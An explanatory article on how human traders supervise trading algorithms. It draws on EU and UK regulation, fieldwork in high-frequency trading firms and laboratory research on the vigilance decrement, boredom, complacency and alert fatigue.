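# Vigilance, boredom and alert fatigue among traders who supervise algorithms

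## What does supervising a trading algorithm involve?

A trading algorithm is software that decides on, prices or places orders without a person approving each one. Banks, hedge funds, brokers and specialised trading firms run such software in shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. They employ algorithm supervisors, traders whose main task is to watch the running algorithms, adjust their settings and stop them when needed. The software may run for hours without intervention and then lose a large sum in minutes. Psychologists have studied whether people can stay attentive through long stretches of normal running and still react well when something breaks, but they have done so far more in pilots and plant operators than in traders.

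Supervising trading algorithms is a fairly new job. *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2016) describes a move from electronic "hand" trading, in which a trader clicked a mouse to send each order, to programs that decide and execute by themselves. Nobody could approve such orders one at a time. In one of the paper's examples, a price change in New York takes around 13 milliseconds to move the price of a related futures contract in Chicago, and the fastest firms react in about 8. By February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, regarded professional trading without algorithms as the exception (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

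### Two kinds of algorithm

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same instrument at the same time, and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose a share trades at about £10. The algorithm offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. If both trades go through, the firm earns £20. If only the purchase does, the firm holds 1,000 shares that may fall in value, so the algorithm lowers both prices a little to attract a buyer and deter more sellers. To set these prices, the algorithm needs a good estimate of the share's current value. If its price data freeze while the market falls to £9.90, it keeps buying at £9.99 from anyone who notices in time.

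An execution algorithm has a different task, which is to fill a large order without moving the price too far. A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares would push the price up if it sent the whole order at once. *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), by the consultancy iason, describes the usual mechanism. The software takes the large "parent" order, together with limits on time, price, venues and share of market volume, and slices it into small "child" orders, continuously deciding how much to send, when, where and how aggressively. With a cap of 10 per cent of volume, if 60,000 shares changed hands in a quarter of an hour, it would buy at most 6,000 in that time. The dangerous fault is a loop, in which the software fails to track what it has already bought and keeps buying. ESMA therefore wants firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent. The American broker Knight Capital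 had a fault of this sort in 2012.

The legal definition of algorithmic trading is wider than the one used above. ESMA includes any order for which a computer sets the price, timing, quantity or another parameter, even if a trader authorises the order before it is sent. A trader who authorises every order regularly makes small decisions, unlike one who supervises an algorithm that runs freely, so findings about order-by-order approval may not apply to supervising free-running algorithms.

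### Who watches

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out who must monitor a firm's trading algorithms. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the text in force there is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British markets. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the firm's risk management staff or an independent risk control function. The independent staff may work for an outside company, but they must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge him. Presumably they must be independent because a trader who profits from an algorithm may hesitate to switch it off.

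Technical staff keep the data feeds, servers and exchange connections running. The regulation's article on real-time monitoring gives them no separate duty, but a trader can do little about a failed connection without them. ESMA gives the IT department a supporting role when trading, risk and compliance staff set the limits on an algorithm's orders.

Compliance staff look for market abuse, such as placing orders only to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they execute. Under the FCA text, the firm's surveillance system must produce usable alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the work is manual. A compliance analyst therefore works through a queue of the previous day's cases, with time to think about each. An algorithm supervisor has to catch a fault while it is happening, so evidence about one job is weak evidence about the other.

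### The working day

Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) interviewed 14 senior market participants between October and December 2011 for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, part of the UK Government's Foresight project on computer trading. An executive at an electronic market-making firm told them that his systems were generally fully automated, so "we call the traders anti-traders". When the market behaves oddly or a system goes down, the trader's job is to wind down the firm's position until somebody understands what is going on.

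A manager at a quantitative hedge fund described more active work. His traders constantly adjust the weight that the algorithm gives to each input when it sets prices, which leaves them little time to be bored, whereas the job in the earlier account is mostly waiting. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different firms, and a single supervisor may do some of both kinds of work.

The interviews are weak evidence for anything beyond that. Almost fifteen years ago, Beunza and colleagues approached more than 60 people and interviewed 14. Eleven were senior managers, one of them at a broker that did not use computer-based trading; the others were a programmer, a consultant and a specialist in market structure. None was a working desk trader, so the "anti-trader" is a manager's description of his staff. The prepared questions covered infrastructure, innovation, contacts, crises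 and the future, but not attention, tiredness or alerts. The researchers caution that they relied on what people told them at a single point in time and did not observe them at work.

The interviews also don't cover how the day begins, so the regulation is a better guide. Under the FCA text, before a firm deploys an algorithm it must set limits on the number of instruments, on the price, value and number of orders, on positions, and on the number of venues. It must also tell the traders in charge about changes to how its systems work, and reconcile its trading records with those of exchanges and brokers. A supervisor's start-up checks therefore plausibly include confirming that overnight positions match across these records, that the right version of the software has the right limits, and that prices are arriving from every venue.

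Once trading starts, the supervisor watches positions and profit. Warning signs include a position that grows when it should stay near zero, a sudden loss, and a suspiciously large gain. Much of the useful information comes from outside the firm's screens. One hedge fund manager told Beunza and colleagues that some outside counterparty failed several times a month. The market-making executive complained that exchanges' status pages were sometimes wrong, and sometimes crashed because everybody was looking at them. Shouts from a couple of traders alerted another manager to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He said he would normally have blamed a fall like that, with no news to explain it, on a typing error.

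News is a problem because most models cannot process it. The head of a small quantitative fund told Beunza and colleagues that when the market jumps two or three per cent on an announcement, his model's confidence in its forecast drops and it automatically sells off its positions. Before a scheduled announcement, such as an interest-rate decision, a supervisor can pause an algorithm or widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, although none of the interviewees quoted in the study describes doing so.

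Supervisors have to decide when to stop an algorithm and what to do with anything it has already bought. The same fund manager shuts trading down when market data arrive late, since the model is then working from unreliable prices. Under the FCA text, every firm must have a kill function, a control that cancels an algorithm's open orders; separate articles deal with shutting the algorithm down. Cancelling orders leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. If the market maker with the frozen data has bought 40,000 shares at £9.99 and the market price is £9.90, the firm is £3,600 down and still owns the shares. The supervisor has to decide whether to sell at once, perhaps driving the price lower, or hold the shares and risk further losses. Under the regulation, the shutdown itself must not create disorder in the market.

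Some stops are automatic. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff decides to restart it.

Handover is the least documented part of the day. The FCA text requires that regulators and exchanges can reach monitoring staff at all times and that firms test their out-of-hours contacts, but its articles on monitoring do not prescribe what a departing supervisor must tell the next one. Futures markets were already moving towards 24-hour trading when one of Beunza and colleagues' interviewees, who helped run a trading venue, asked why shares should not follow. He also described an incident of the sort worth passing on at handover. When his staff rang a member firm about a data problem, the firm mentioned that someone there had accidentally turned off an automatic protection across all its markets.

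### What the law asks of the person watching

A firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading throughout the hours in which it sends orders. Its systems must generate an alert, meaning a sound, message or pop-up intended to get a person's attention, within five seconds of the relevant event. They must also alert staff when an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic pause in trading. The parallel EU regulation for trading venues explains that, to be effective, alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows, and so within five seconds at most.

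The five-second limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, but neither requirement specifies a number of seconds or minutes. The articles on monitoring in the FCA text also do not limit how many algorithms one person may watch, how long they may watch without a break, or how many alerts they may receive. Firms must review every year how well their abuse surveillance system limits false alerts and missed cases, but the article on real-time monitoring contains no such requirement. A system that sends its supervisor hundreds of pointless alerts a day can still meet the five-second limit.

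These duties have changed little. In the EU, ESMA's 2026 briefing is not binding and builds on the existing articles. It strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader when an order nears a limit but can be overridden. A Citigroup trader overrode such a warning in 2022 before a mistaken order reached the market. In Britain, the banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), amended the article on firms' annual self-assessment from 23 October 2025 through *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025). The FCA's version changed on the same date. The monitoring article did not change. The FCA is consulting until 6 November 2026 on removing short-selling flags from the regulation's record-keeping requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*,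 which reports no proposal on monitoring.

On 21 August 2025, the FCA published a review of ten firms' algorithmic trading controls, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations well, but that the regulator found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and abuse surveillance.

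### Vigilance, boredom, complacency and alert fatigue

Vigilance is sustained attention to a source of information to detect rare events. It tends to weaken the longer a person keeps watch, and psychologists call the resulting drop in detection or slowing of response the vigilance decrement. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but finding nothing in the task to engage with. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Alert fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly, less strongly or not at all after receiving many that needed no action.

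Lapses of vigilance, boredom, complacency and alert fatigue are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Any of them could explain why the supervisor of the market-making algorithm does not react to the frozen price data. In a lapse of vigilance, she may be looking at the price display, three hours into her watch, and fail to register that the numbers have stopped moving, even if she isn't bored. If she is bored, she may pick up her phone and miss the fault, though a supervisor can also be bored and miserable and still catch it. If she is complacent, she is wide awake but busy with something else, and has not opened the data display since Monday because the feed has given no trouble for months. With alert fatigue, a warning appears within five seconds, but she clicks it away like the forty harmless ones before it.

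Shorter monitoring shifts might help the supervisor who stared at the display without taking in what it showed, but they would do nothing about the forty harmless warnings. An incident report that records only that the trader failed to react does not show which of these explanations applies.

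## What do traders do when nothing is happening?

The few researchers who have sat with algorithm supervisors describe quiet rooms where people write code, check their screens and seldom go far from their desks. They did most of this fieldwork between 2014 and 2016 in high-frequency trading firms, whose algorithms send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second or less. They mainly studied bodies, emotions and secrecy, and none measured attention or boredom. Still, their accounts describe a supervisor's uneventful hours more directly than the managers' accounts in the previous section.

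*Markets, Bodies, Rhythms* (Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange, 2015) draws on interviews with 22 current or former high-frequency traders and more than 40 other people, including software developers, exchange officials and regulators. The interviews took place in Chicago, London and New York between April 2014 and February 2015. The researchers also spent six weeks at a Wall Street firm in spring 2014 and returned in October. *Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016) draws on 82 interviews and visits to five firms, the longest of which also lasted six weeks. Lange worked on both papers and the six-week stay is probably the same one, so where the papers agree, they may be describing the same trading room. She also combined details from several settings in her 2016 account to protect the traders' identities.

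Seyfert's *Automation and Affect* covers more firms. Between 2014 and 2016 he visited 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia and talked to about 50 people, most of them at high-frequency firms trading their own money. All three studies are about people who supervise algorithms, many of whom also design or program them.

### Watching the algorithm

Borch and colleagues found desks set some distance apart, with each trader surrounded by screens. The traders talked about algorithms, programming languages and software, and rarely mentioned market moves. One trader had two sets of screens. He hardly looked at the set that displayed the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting at an exchange. He watched the other six screens, which showed what his algorithms were doing, their code, and graphs such as yield curves.

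His choice makes sense because he couldn't have followed individual trades. By Borch and colleagues' figures, data could travel from Chicago to New York and back some forty times while he blinked. He could still judge whether the algorithm was behaving as usual, but ignoring the market screens may make some faults harder to notice. In the earlier example of frozen price data, an algorithm goes on offering £9.99 for shares worth £9.90, and the easiest way to notice is to compare its prices with the market's. A trader who doesn't watch the market needs some other sign, such as a position that keeps growing.

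The traders Seyfert met had more to look at. Their screens showed market movements, trades, profits and losses, internal emails, the state of network connections and several kinds of news. Nobody can take all this in at once, so a trader looks from window to window in a set order, although a sound may draw his attention to another screen. Seyfert gives no timings, but suppose a trader has twelve windows and looks at each for five seconds. A full round takes a minute, so a fault that appears just after he looks away can go unseen for 55 seconds. On a quiet morning he would make the same round sixty times an hour and find nothing.

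When something looks odd, Seyfert's traders check whether an unusual order was correct and search the headlines for an explanation. One said that if a share behaved strangely or there were rumours of a takeover, he would widen the gap between his buying and selling prices while he looked for more information and, as a last resort, stop quoting prices.

Beverungen and Lange, in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* (2018), consider how traders cope with machines that act faster than people can perceive. Conscious perception lags behind events by about half a second, and they suggest that traders develop "modes of awareness" that allow for this delay. That would fit the man who watched his algorithms and ignored the order book. But their argument is about the speed of attention, while a supervisor in the fourth quiet hour of a watch has trouble sustaining it.

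Some interruptions to quiet periods are scheduled. A few times a day, around the release of important economic figures, the traders whom Borch and colleagues followed withdrew their offers, waited, and then resumed. One of them called this "whitening out". Releases can be late, however. Seyfert gives the example of 6 March 2015, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its jobs figures about 62 seconds late. An algorithm set to restart one minute after the scheduled release would have restarted about two seconds before the actual one, unless a supervisor had noticed the delay and held it back. Scheduled announcements break up the day, and supervisors know to concentrate around them, but they don't help with a fault that appears when nothing is due.

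### Doing nothing on purpose

Supervisors sometimes leave an algorithm alone even though they would like to step in. In *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017), Borch and Lange used interviews, observation and how-to books to study what a good high-frequency trader is supposed to be like. They found that traders struggle to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms and discipline themselves to stay detached.

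Seyfert describes algorithms that are hard to leave alone because they accumulate small losses in normal times and make large profits during rare market events. Their supervisor has to spend most of the time watching them lose money without intervening. Suppose one loses £2,000 on each of 19 days and earns £60,000 on the twentieth. It makes £22,000 overall, but a supervisor who loses his nerve and stops it at the end of day fifteen is £30,000 down and misses the gain.

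It is difficult to judge traders' attention by watching a trading room, because a trader who is holding back from trading looks much like one who is bored or has stopped paying attention. The how-to books are of limited help, since they describe how traders should behave.

### Leaving the desk

The manager of a trading group told Borch and colleagues that "you can't have three hours where you are out and don't check the algo". His remark suggests that traders sometimes left their screens, though he probably didn't mean three hours as an exact limit.

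Many traders monitored their algorithms away from their desks with a phone application that alerted them when something abnormal happened. These alerts regularly interrupted the researchers' interviews. The phone would vibrate or flash, and the trader would glance at it, apologise and hurry back to his desk. Borch and colleagues interpret the phone as a way for traders to stay in step with their algorithms when they are away from the screens.

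The traders responded quickly, but they relied on phone alerts to notice trouble. A trader who relies on alerts can sit and talk to a sociologist because he doesn't have to keep watch, and he will hear only about the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to program an alert for. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that these traders were ready to respond, but not that they were vigilant. Borch and colleagues also don't report how many of the alerts turned out to matter.

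Other desks allow much less freedom. Seyfert observed traders working in three consecutive shifts who needed a replacement even for lunch or a trip to the toilet. One of his interviews, with a head of trading who also managed the changeovers, ran into the lunch break, and the traders grew increasingly irritated as their break shrank. Such a rule keeps somebody at the desk, but it also means that a bored or drowsy trader cannot just get up and walk around.

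The need for replacements may also explain some of the stories Borch and colleagues heard about traders so fixated on their algorithms that they did not even go to the toilet. Some of these traders may have been fascinated, but others may have stayed because they had nobody to take over. The stories are industry anecdotes, and the researchers do not claim to have measured how long anyone went without a break.

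Seyfert also saw one case, in a slow market, in which computers traded with little or no human supervision. He considers such cases very rare and says they tend to involve simple strategies with low profit margins. If firms are most willing to leave slow markets unattended, some of the most boring supervisory jobs may not exist. Fieldwork in busy, profitable firms would not show how supervisors at other firms cope with slow markets.

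### The night watch

The American traders Borch and colleagues followed dealt in futures on a market open 23 hours a day. Some developed and monitored algorithms during the day, and others monitored them at night. It was "not uncommon" for the night traders to fall asleep on their shift, which the researchers attribute to the body's natural rhythms being badly suited to night work. This is the clearest report in any of these studies of supervisors failing to watch, but it is brief. The researchers give no count and do not say whether they saw anyone asleep or only heard about it, or whether a sleeping trader ever missed a fault.

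Developers often found it hard to leave their algorithms with somebody else. According to Borch and colleagues, monitoring an algorithm properly requires understanding in detail how it works, and the developer has to trust that the person on watch will call in time if something looks "out of normal". Traders often described their ideal colleague as a "machine", someone who could work on his code for two days without sleep. Borch and colleagues also report that traders might use "optimizing" substances to keep up with their algorithms, by day as well as at night. They do not name the substances or say how many traders took them, so their account does not show that stimulant use was common.

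Secrecy probably makes the developer's problem worse. Lange describes firms that divide the work of building an algorithm so that no employee can leave with the whole strategy. Programmers see fragments of the code, and most of the traders she talked to had no access to the source code. One told her that he knew in theory what was in the "box" that ran his strategy, but would not know what he was looking at if he opened it. A partner at a company that supplies technology to such firms said that even the head of trading sometimes did not know exactly what an algorithm was doing.

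Seyfert sees less of a difficulty, because he thinks a supervisor needs to know what behaviour to expect from the algorithm and what sort of market it was built for, but does not need to read its code. That seems right for noticing that something is odd. An experienced night trader could see that an algorithm was trading twice as often as usual without knowing its code. But he would also have to decide whether the extra trading was a fault or a sensible reaction to an unusual market, and for that he may need to wake the developer. If he does so several times for nothing, he may hesitate to call again.

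Lange describes another safeguard besides the night trader, a separate risk and capital team whose developers build in price limits to catch mistyped orders and loss limits that stop the system when the market becomes extremely volatile. These limits work whether or not anyone is awake, but they only cap the damage. With a loss limit of £50,000, a faulty algorithm could lose that much before the system stopped it, whereas an alert supervisor might have stopped it at £5,000.

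How much night work a firm needs depends on when its markets are open and where its staff are. Most of the firms that Seyfert talked to traded in Europe and North America and ran their desks from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time. A desk in London can cover those hours in one long day without night work, but a desk in New York has to start at 2 a.m. in winter.

Longer market hours add to the problem. Three equal shifts would each last about four hours and twenty minutes in a thirteen-hour trading day. In a 23-hour day, each would last seven hours and forty minutes, and at least one would fall mostly at night. A firm could hire more people, share the supervision with an office in another time zone, or switch its algorithms off overnight. British and EU law would not allow it to leave them running unsupervised. The overnight hours may also be quieter than the day, which would give supervisors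 the least to do when they are sleepiest.

### Does automation demand more attention?

Seyfert argues that automation draws people further into trading, contrary to the common belief that it pushes them out. He begins with what the software cannot handle. One trader told him that models were very useful for "the 95 % standard stuff", but that automating the last one per cent might take 80 per cent of a developer's time. The trader feared that a fully automatic system would miss the rare event that could ruin the firm, and he also wanted people there to profit from such events, because prices become exaggerated when everyone else is panicking. Another trader said his firm's operators occasionally traded by hand when the market offered more volume than the system could absorb.

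Beverungen and Lange reach a similar conclusion in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, arguing that competition and the necessary "stupidity" of fast algorithms limit how far firms can automate. Seyfert relies on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in the early 1980s that the more advanced an industrial control system is, the more its human operator may matter.

Seyfert then compares supervisors of algorithms with traders in two earlier periods. After the stock ticker was invented in 1867, some traders became so fascinated by it that they neglected their trading. Later, traders who dealt by hand on screens watched them all day. Supervisors of algorithms have even more screens, sometimes curved around them, and many also listen to coded sounds. Seyfert concludes that the bond between person and machine has become more intense, by which he means more than that the person is busier.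 In a later book, *Beziehungsweisen* (2019), he argues that social relations can be passive as well as active, and uses high-frequency traders' immersion in their systems as one of two case studies.

Seyfert makes a convincing case that firms still need people, supported by his interviews and by the use of shifts and replacements for toilet breaks. He has much weaker evidence that supervisors pay closer attention than earlier traders did. He relies on other scholars for the earlier periods, and he illustrates trading by hand with a handbook cover that shows a trader facing six screens. By his own account, traders of that generation were already glued to what they saw. Extra screens and sounds show that a firm wants its supervisors' attention, but the firm may have added them because that attention tends to wander.

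Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beta for Alpha*, recorded the brain activity of 16 day traders at a Chinese firm between 22 October and 2 December 2025. These traders bought and sold shares themselves rather than supervising algorithms, and typically held each position for about a minute. Each wore a headset with a forehead sensor for two hours a day, in alternate weeks.

From these recordings the researchers calculated an engagement index for every second. The index is the strength of the brain's beta waves, which accompany concentration, divided by the combined strength of its alpha and theta waves, which accompany relaxation and drowsiness:

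engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

If beta is 30 and alpha and theta are each 60, the index is 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25. Individual traders' medians ranged from 0.18 to 0.35.

The engagement index stayed flat until about a minute before a trade, rose sharply, peaked as the trade went through and soon fell back. It also tended to be higher in the morning than in the afternoon. Trades that followed a larger rise tended to do better, but traders did no better, and possibly a little worse, when their background level was high. Chen and colleagues warn that the rise may not cause the profit, since a good opportunity could produce both.

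Even people who trade every few minutes for a share of the profits do not concentrate equally hard all the time. A supervisor whose algorithms do the trading has fewer decisions to make, so his engagement may stay near its background level for hours, though this is an inference from a different job. The Chinese traders could also safely relax between trades because they chose when to trade and could concentrate in time, whereas a supervisor does not know when a fault will occur.

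The recordings have limits even for people who trade by hand. Most covered only the first hour of each two-hour market session, so they do not show what happens late in a long watch. A single forehead sensor is also a crude instrument, and the study is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Are these traders bored?

The evidence of boredom is indirect, and most of it can be interpreted in more than one way. Neither Borch and colleagues nor Seyfert quotes a trader who says he is bored.

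Boredom may well make it harder to stay awake at three in the morning, but the fieldwork cannot show whether the night traders slept because they were bored or because they were tired. Tired people fall asleep at night even when their job is interesting. Most of the Chinese day traders napped during their lunch break and woke five or ten minutes before the market reopened, although their job was fast-moving and they kept half of their net trading profits.

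On one of Seyfert's visits, the head of trading remarked on how slow the market was, which he could tell from how little noise the trading system was making. Seyfert does not describe what the traders at the desk were doing, so the visit is evidence only that they had an opportunity to be bored.

Lange says more about how people fill the time they can spare from their screens. At the first firm she visited, she had to wait for an appointment because the trader was busy coding for a colleague. Others joked and discussed the latest regulations and lawsuits. Another time, several traders and developers sat in a circle and questioned a candidate for a programming job, partly to find out what his current employer was doing.

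Coding is probably the main reason many high-frequency traders are not bored. When the market is quiet, they can improve the current algorithm or write the next one. This relieves their boredom but doesn't keep their attention on the algorithm that is running. A trader absorbed in a difficult piece of code would truthfully say that he can't tear himself away from his screen, but he may fail to notice that a position has been growing for ten minutes. The fieldworkers' picture of absorbed traders and the psychologists' prediction of missed faults could therefore both be correct, even of the same person.

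Supervisors who do not write code cannot relieve boredom this way. They may include the night traders whom Borch and colleagues describe as monitoring algorithms that others develop by day. They may also include the "anti-traders" at the market-making firm in the previous section, whose manager expected them to step in when things went wrong. Boredom is more likely to be a serious problem for these two groups than for the programmer-traders who feature most often in the fieldwork.

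The main evidence on the other side is that supervisors worry. Seyfert describes supervision as psychologically draining and quotes two people who felt that way. Michael Halls-Moore, a high-frequency trader, said in a 2013 interview that he always worried about what he had left out of his model, and that "there is no sipping Martinis really". J. Roberts, who had given up algorithmic trading to start web companies, wrote in 2010 that a loss was twice as draining as an equal gain was encouraging, even when the machine was doing the trading. If so, supervising an algorithm with equal gains and losses would still be draining overall.

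Both statements come from published sources rather than from the trading rooms Seyfert visited. Roberts was explaining why he had quit, and people who quit are unlikely to be typical. Halls-Moore was talking mostly about the performance of his models, which can worry a trader at home as much as at his desk. In any case, worry does not rule out boredom. A person waiting for a medical test result can be anxious and have nothing to do, and a supervisor with a large position and a motionless screen may be in much the same state.

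Money gives supervisors a reason to stay at their desks. The firms in Seyfert's study mostly trade their own capital, so any loss from a missed fault is their own. The clearest figures on individual pay are for the manual traders in Chen and colleagues' study, who earned an average bonus of about 2,000 yuan ($290) for the two hours a day that the researchers recorded. Pay like this probably makes people try harder to concentrate, but it doesn't make an unchanging screen more interesting. It may also reward a trader for spending quiet hours on a new algorithm instead of watching the old one.

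On balance, the fieldwork gives little reason to think that high-frequency traders who write their own algorithms are bored for much of the day. It does not show whether people who only watch the algorithms are bored, particularly at night.

### What visitors may not see

Interviews could easily miss boredom. Traders who admire colleagues for working like machines may be reluctant to tell a stranger that they spent the morning staring out of the window, and their employers would not be pleased to read it, especially where the law requires constant monitoring. An interview is also a poor sample of a trader's day. If a phone alert interrupts it, the researcher gets a vivid example of how closely traders follow their algorithms, but hours without an alert give the researcher nothing similar to write down.

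The researchers' interests may also have influenced what they recorded. Borch and colleagues were looking for connections between traders' bodies and the rhythms of their algorithms, and Seyfert was looking for emotional bonds between people and machines. A trader who hurries back to his desk is excellent material for either project, but a researcher might not bother to note one who is reading the football results.

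The restrictions on Lange's access are harder to interpret. She could not at first watch trading during the busiest hours, usually before noon, or see the displays of the running algorithms. She acknowledges that she partly saw and heard what the traders wanted her to. Keeping her away from the busiest hours would have made the trading room look calmer than it was, which a firm trying to hide idleness would not want. Without the displays, she also could not have checked whether a trader who seemed to be monitoring his algorithm had missed something.

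A visiting sociologist also changes the traders' day by being there. Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of effect and found no significant difference between the trades their subjects made with the headset on and those they made without it. That is reassuring about people who are busy buying and selling, but less so about supervisors on a slow afternoon, because a sociologist's questions may relieve their boredom.

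## Why does attention fade when little happens?

Most of what psychologists know about fading attention comes from volunteers who watched simple displays in laboratories. A few researchers have tested people with monitoring jobs, such as air traffic controllers. These findings apply to traders who supervise algorithms only by analogy, and the analogy fits some parts of the job better than others.

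### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. Although they were trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

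Mackworth built a clock with a blank white face and a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. Volunteers had to report when the pointer occasionally skipped a step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred. In two-hour sessions, the volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more gradually. Later experimenters confirmed that most of the loss comes early, at least half of it within 15 minutes.

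Volunteers who took a half-hour break after watching for half an hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour with a message urging them to try harder. Mackworth told a third group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. This warning made no difference to their performance.

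The single telephone call both interrupted and encouraged the volunteers, so it cannot show by itself which of the two helped. Shalev calls the message motivating. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption and write that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher may miss a signal because she cannot tell it from the background, or because she notices something odd but doesn't find it convincing enough to report. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two causes by counting both hits (reports of real signals) and false alarms (reports when there was no signal).

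The calculation uses z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the watcher can tell signals from everything else. If d′ is zero, she is guessing. The second, c, is her criterion, or how much evidence she wants before she reports a signal. If c is zero, she leans neither way, and if it is positive, she is reluctant to report.

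Suppose a supervisor spends two hours judging whether bursts of orders from an algorithm are faulty:

| | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% (z = 1.04) | 70% (z = 0.52) |
| False alarms | 5% (z = −1.64) | 2% (z = −2.05) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, c | 0.30 | 0.76 |

She misses twice as many faults in the second hour, 30 per cent instead of 15, but her sensitivity (d′) has barely changed. She can still tell a faulty burst from a harmless one, but has mainly become less willing to report a fault. If her false alarms had stayed at 5 per cent while her hits fell to 70 per cent, d′ would have dropped to 2.17, and the main problem would have been a reduced ability to tell faulty bursts from harmless ones.

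Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether watchers usually become more cautious or less sensitive. That year Broadbent and Gregory concluded that they become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman proposed a compromise in the late 1970s. In the earlier experiments he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, whether events came quickly or slowly. The average fall was substantial, at 0.71 on a standardised scale.

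Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these falls in d′ could be artefacts, because watchers in modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms. Suppose that between the first and second halves of a session, a watcher's hits fall from 85 to 70 per cent and her underlying false-alarm rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. Her true d′ stays at about 3.61, so she has only become more cautious about reporting events. With 200 harmless events in each half, she should make about one false alarm in the first and probably none in the second. If she happens to make one in each, the researcher will calculate that d′ has dropped to 3.10.

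To get round this, Thomson and colleagues asked volunteers to pick out words for four-legged creatures and included words for other animals as tempting wrong answers, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the targets and the tempting words, the volunteers became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the method and the reasoning. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it unwarranted to dismiss them all.

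Jerison and Pickett suggested a third possibility in 1963, that the watcher may have stopped looking. A daydreaming watcher misses signals and raises no false alarms, so in the statistics she looks both more cautious and less sensitive. Researchers have recently tried to separate such lapses from the other two causes by varying the strength of the signals, since a person who isn't looking will miss even an obvious one. The first attempt found evidence of all three causes, but later ones found good evidence only for lapses and caution, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

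The three causes call for different responses from a trading firm. A louder alert might rouse a daydreaming supervisor, but it would do little to help one who saw the strange orders and didn't want to bother the developer.

### What causes the decline?

According to one group of theories, attention fades because watching is hard work, and detecting faint signals uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replace it. According to rival theories, it fades because the watcher has too little to do, gets bored, carries on mechanically and starts thinking about something else. Thomson and colleagues propose a third account, in which the supply of resources stays constant but minds wander by default, and people gradually lose the control needed to keep their thoughts on the task.

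Researchers can test the first two theories against each other by making the task more demanding. Performance should fall faster if watching exhausts people, and hold up better if they are understimulated. Hemmerich and colleagues report that researchers have found both results, and the kind of demand may explain part of the conflict. Performance tends to decline faster when signals are harder to see. People often do better when the task is more varied or engaging, and in some experiments when they have a second task. In one experiment, volunteers' performance declined under low and high mental load but not under an intermediate load, though researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

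Testing the third theory requires a separate measure of mental control. In one task, volunteers indicate which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. They also report when the middle arrow is out of line, which happens occasionally. The errors caused by the neighbouring arrows measure control, and the volunteers' success in spotting out-of-line arrows measures vigilance. Volunteers whose control declined more also tended to lose more vigilance, but the correlation was fairly small, and another study found no decline in control.

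The theory that attention fades because mental resources run out has trouble explaining Mackworth's telephone call, since a short message should not restore them. Some researchers suggest that the brain keeps an energy reserve and draws on it when a task seems worth the effort, but they have little direct evidence. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. On that view, a supervisor looking for small price differences may tire, while one watching a nearly motionless screen at night may find their mind wandering.

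### Rare signals

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, whatever the length of the watch. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed volunteers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the total. When these rows were rarer, the volunteers reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, so rarity had made the volunteers more cautious about reporting.

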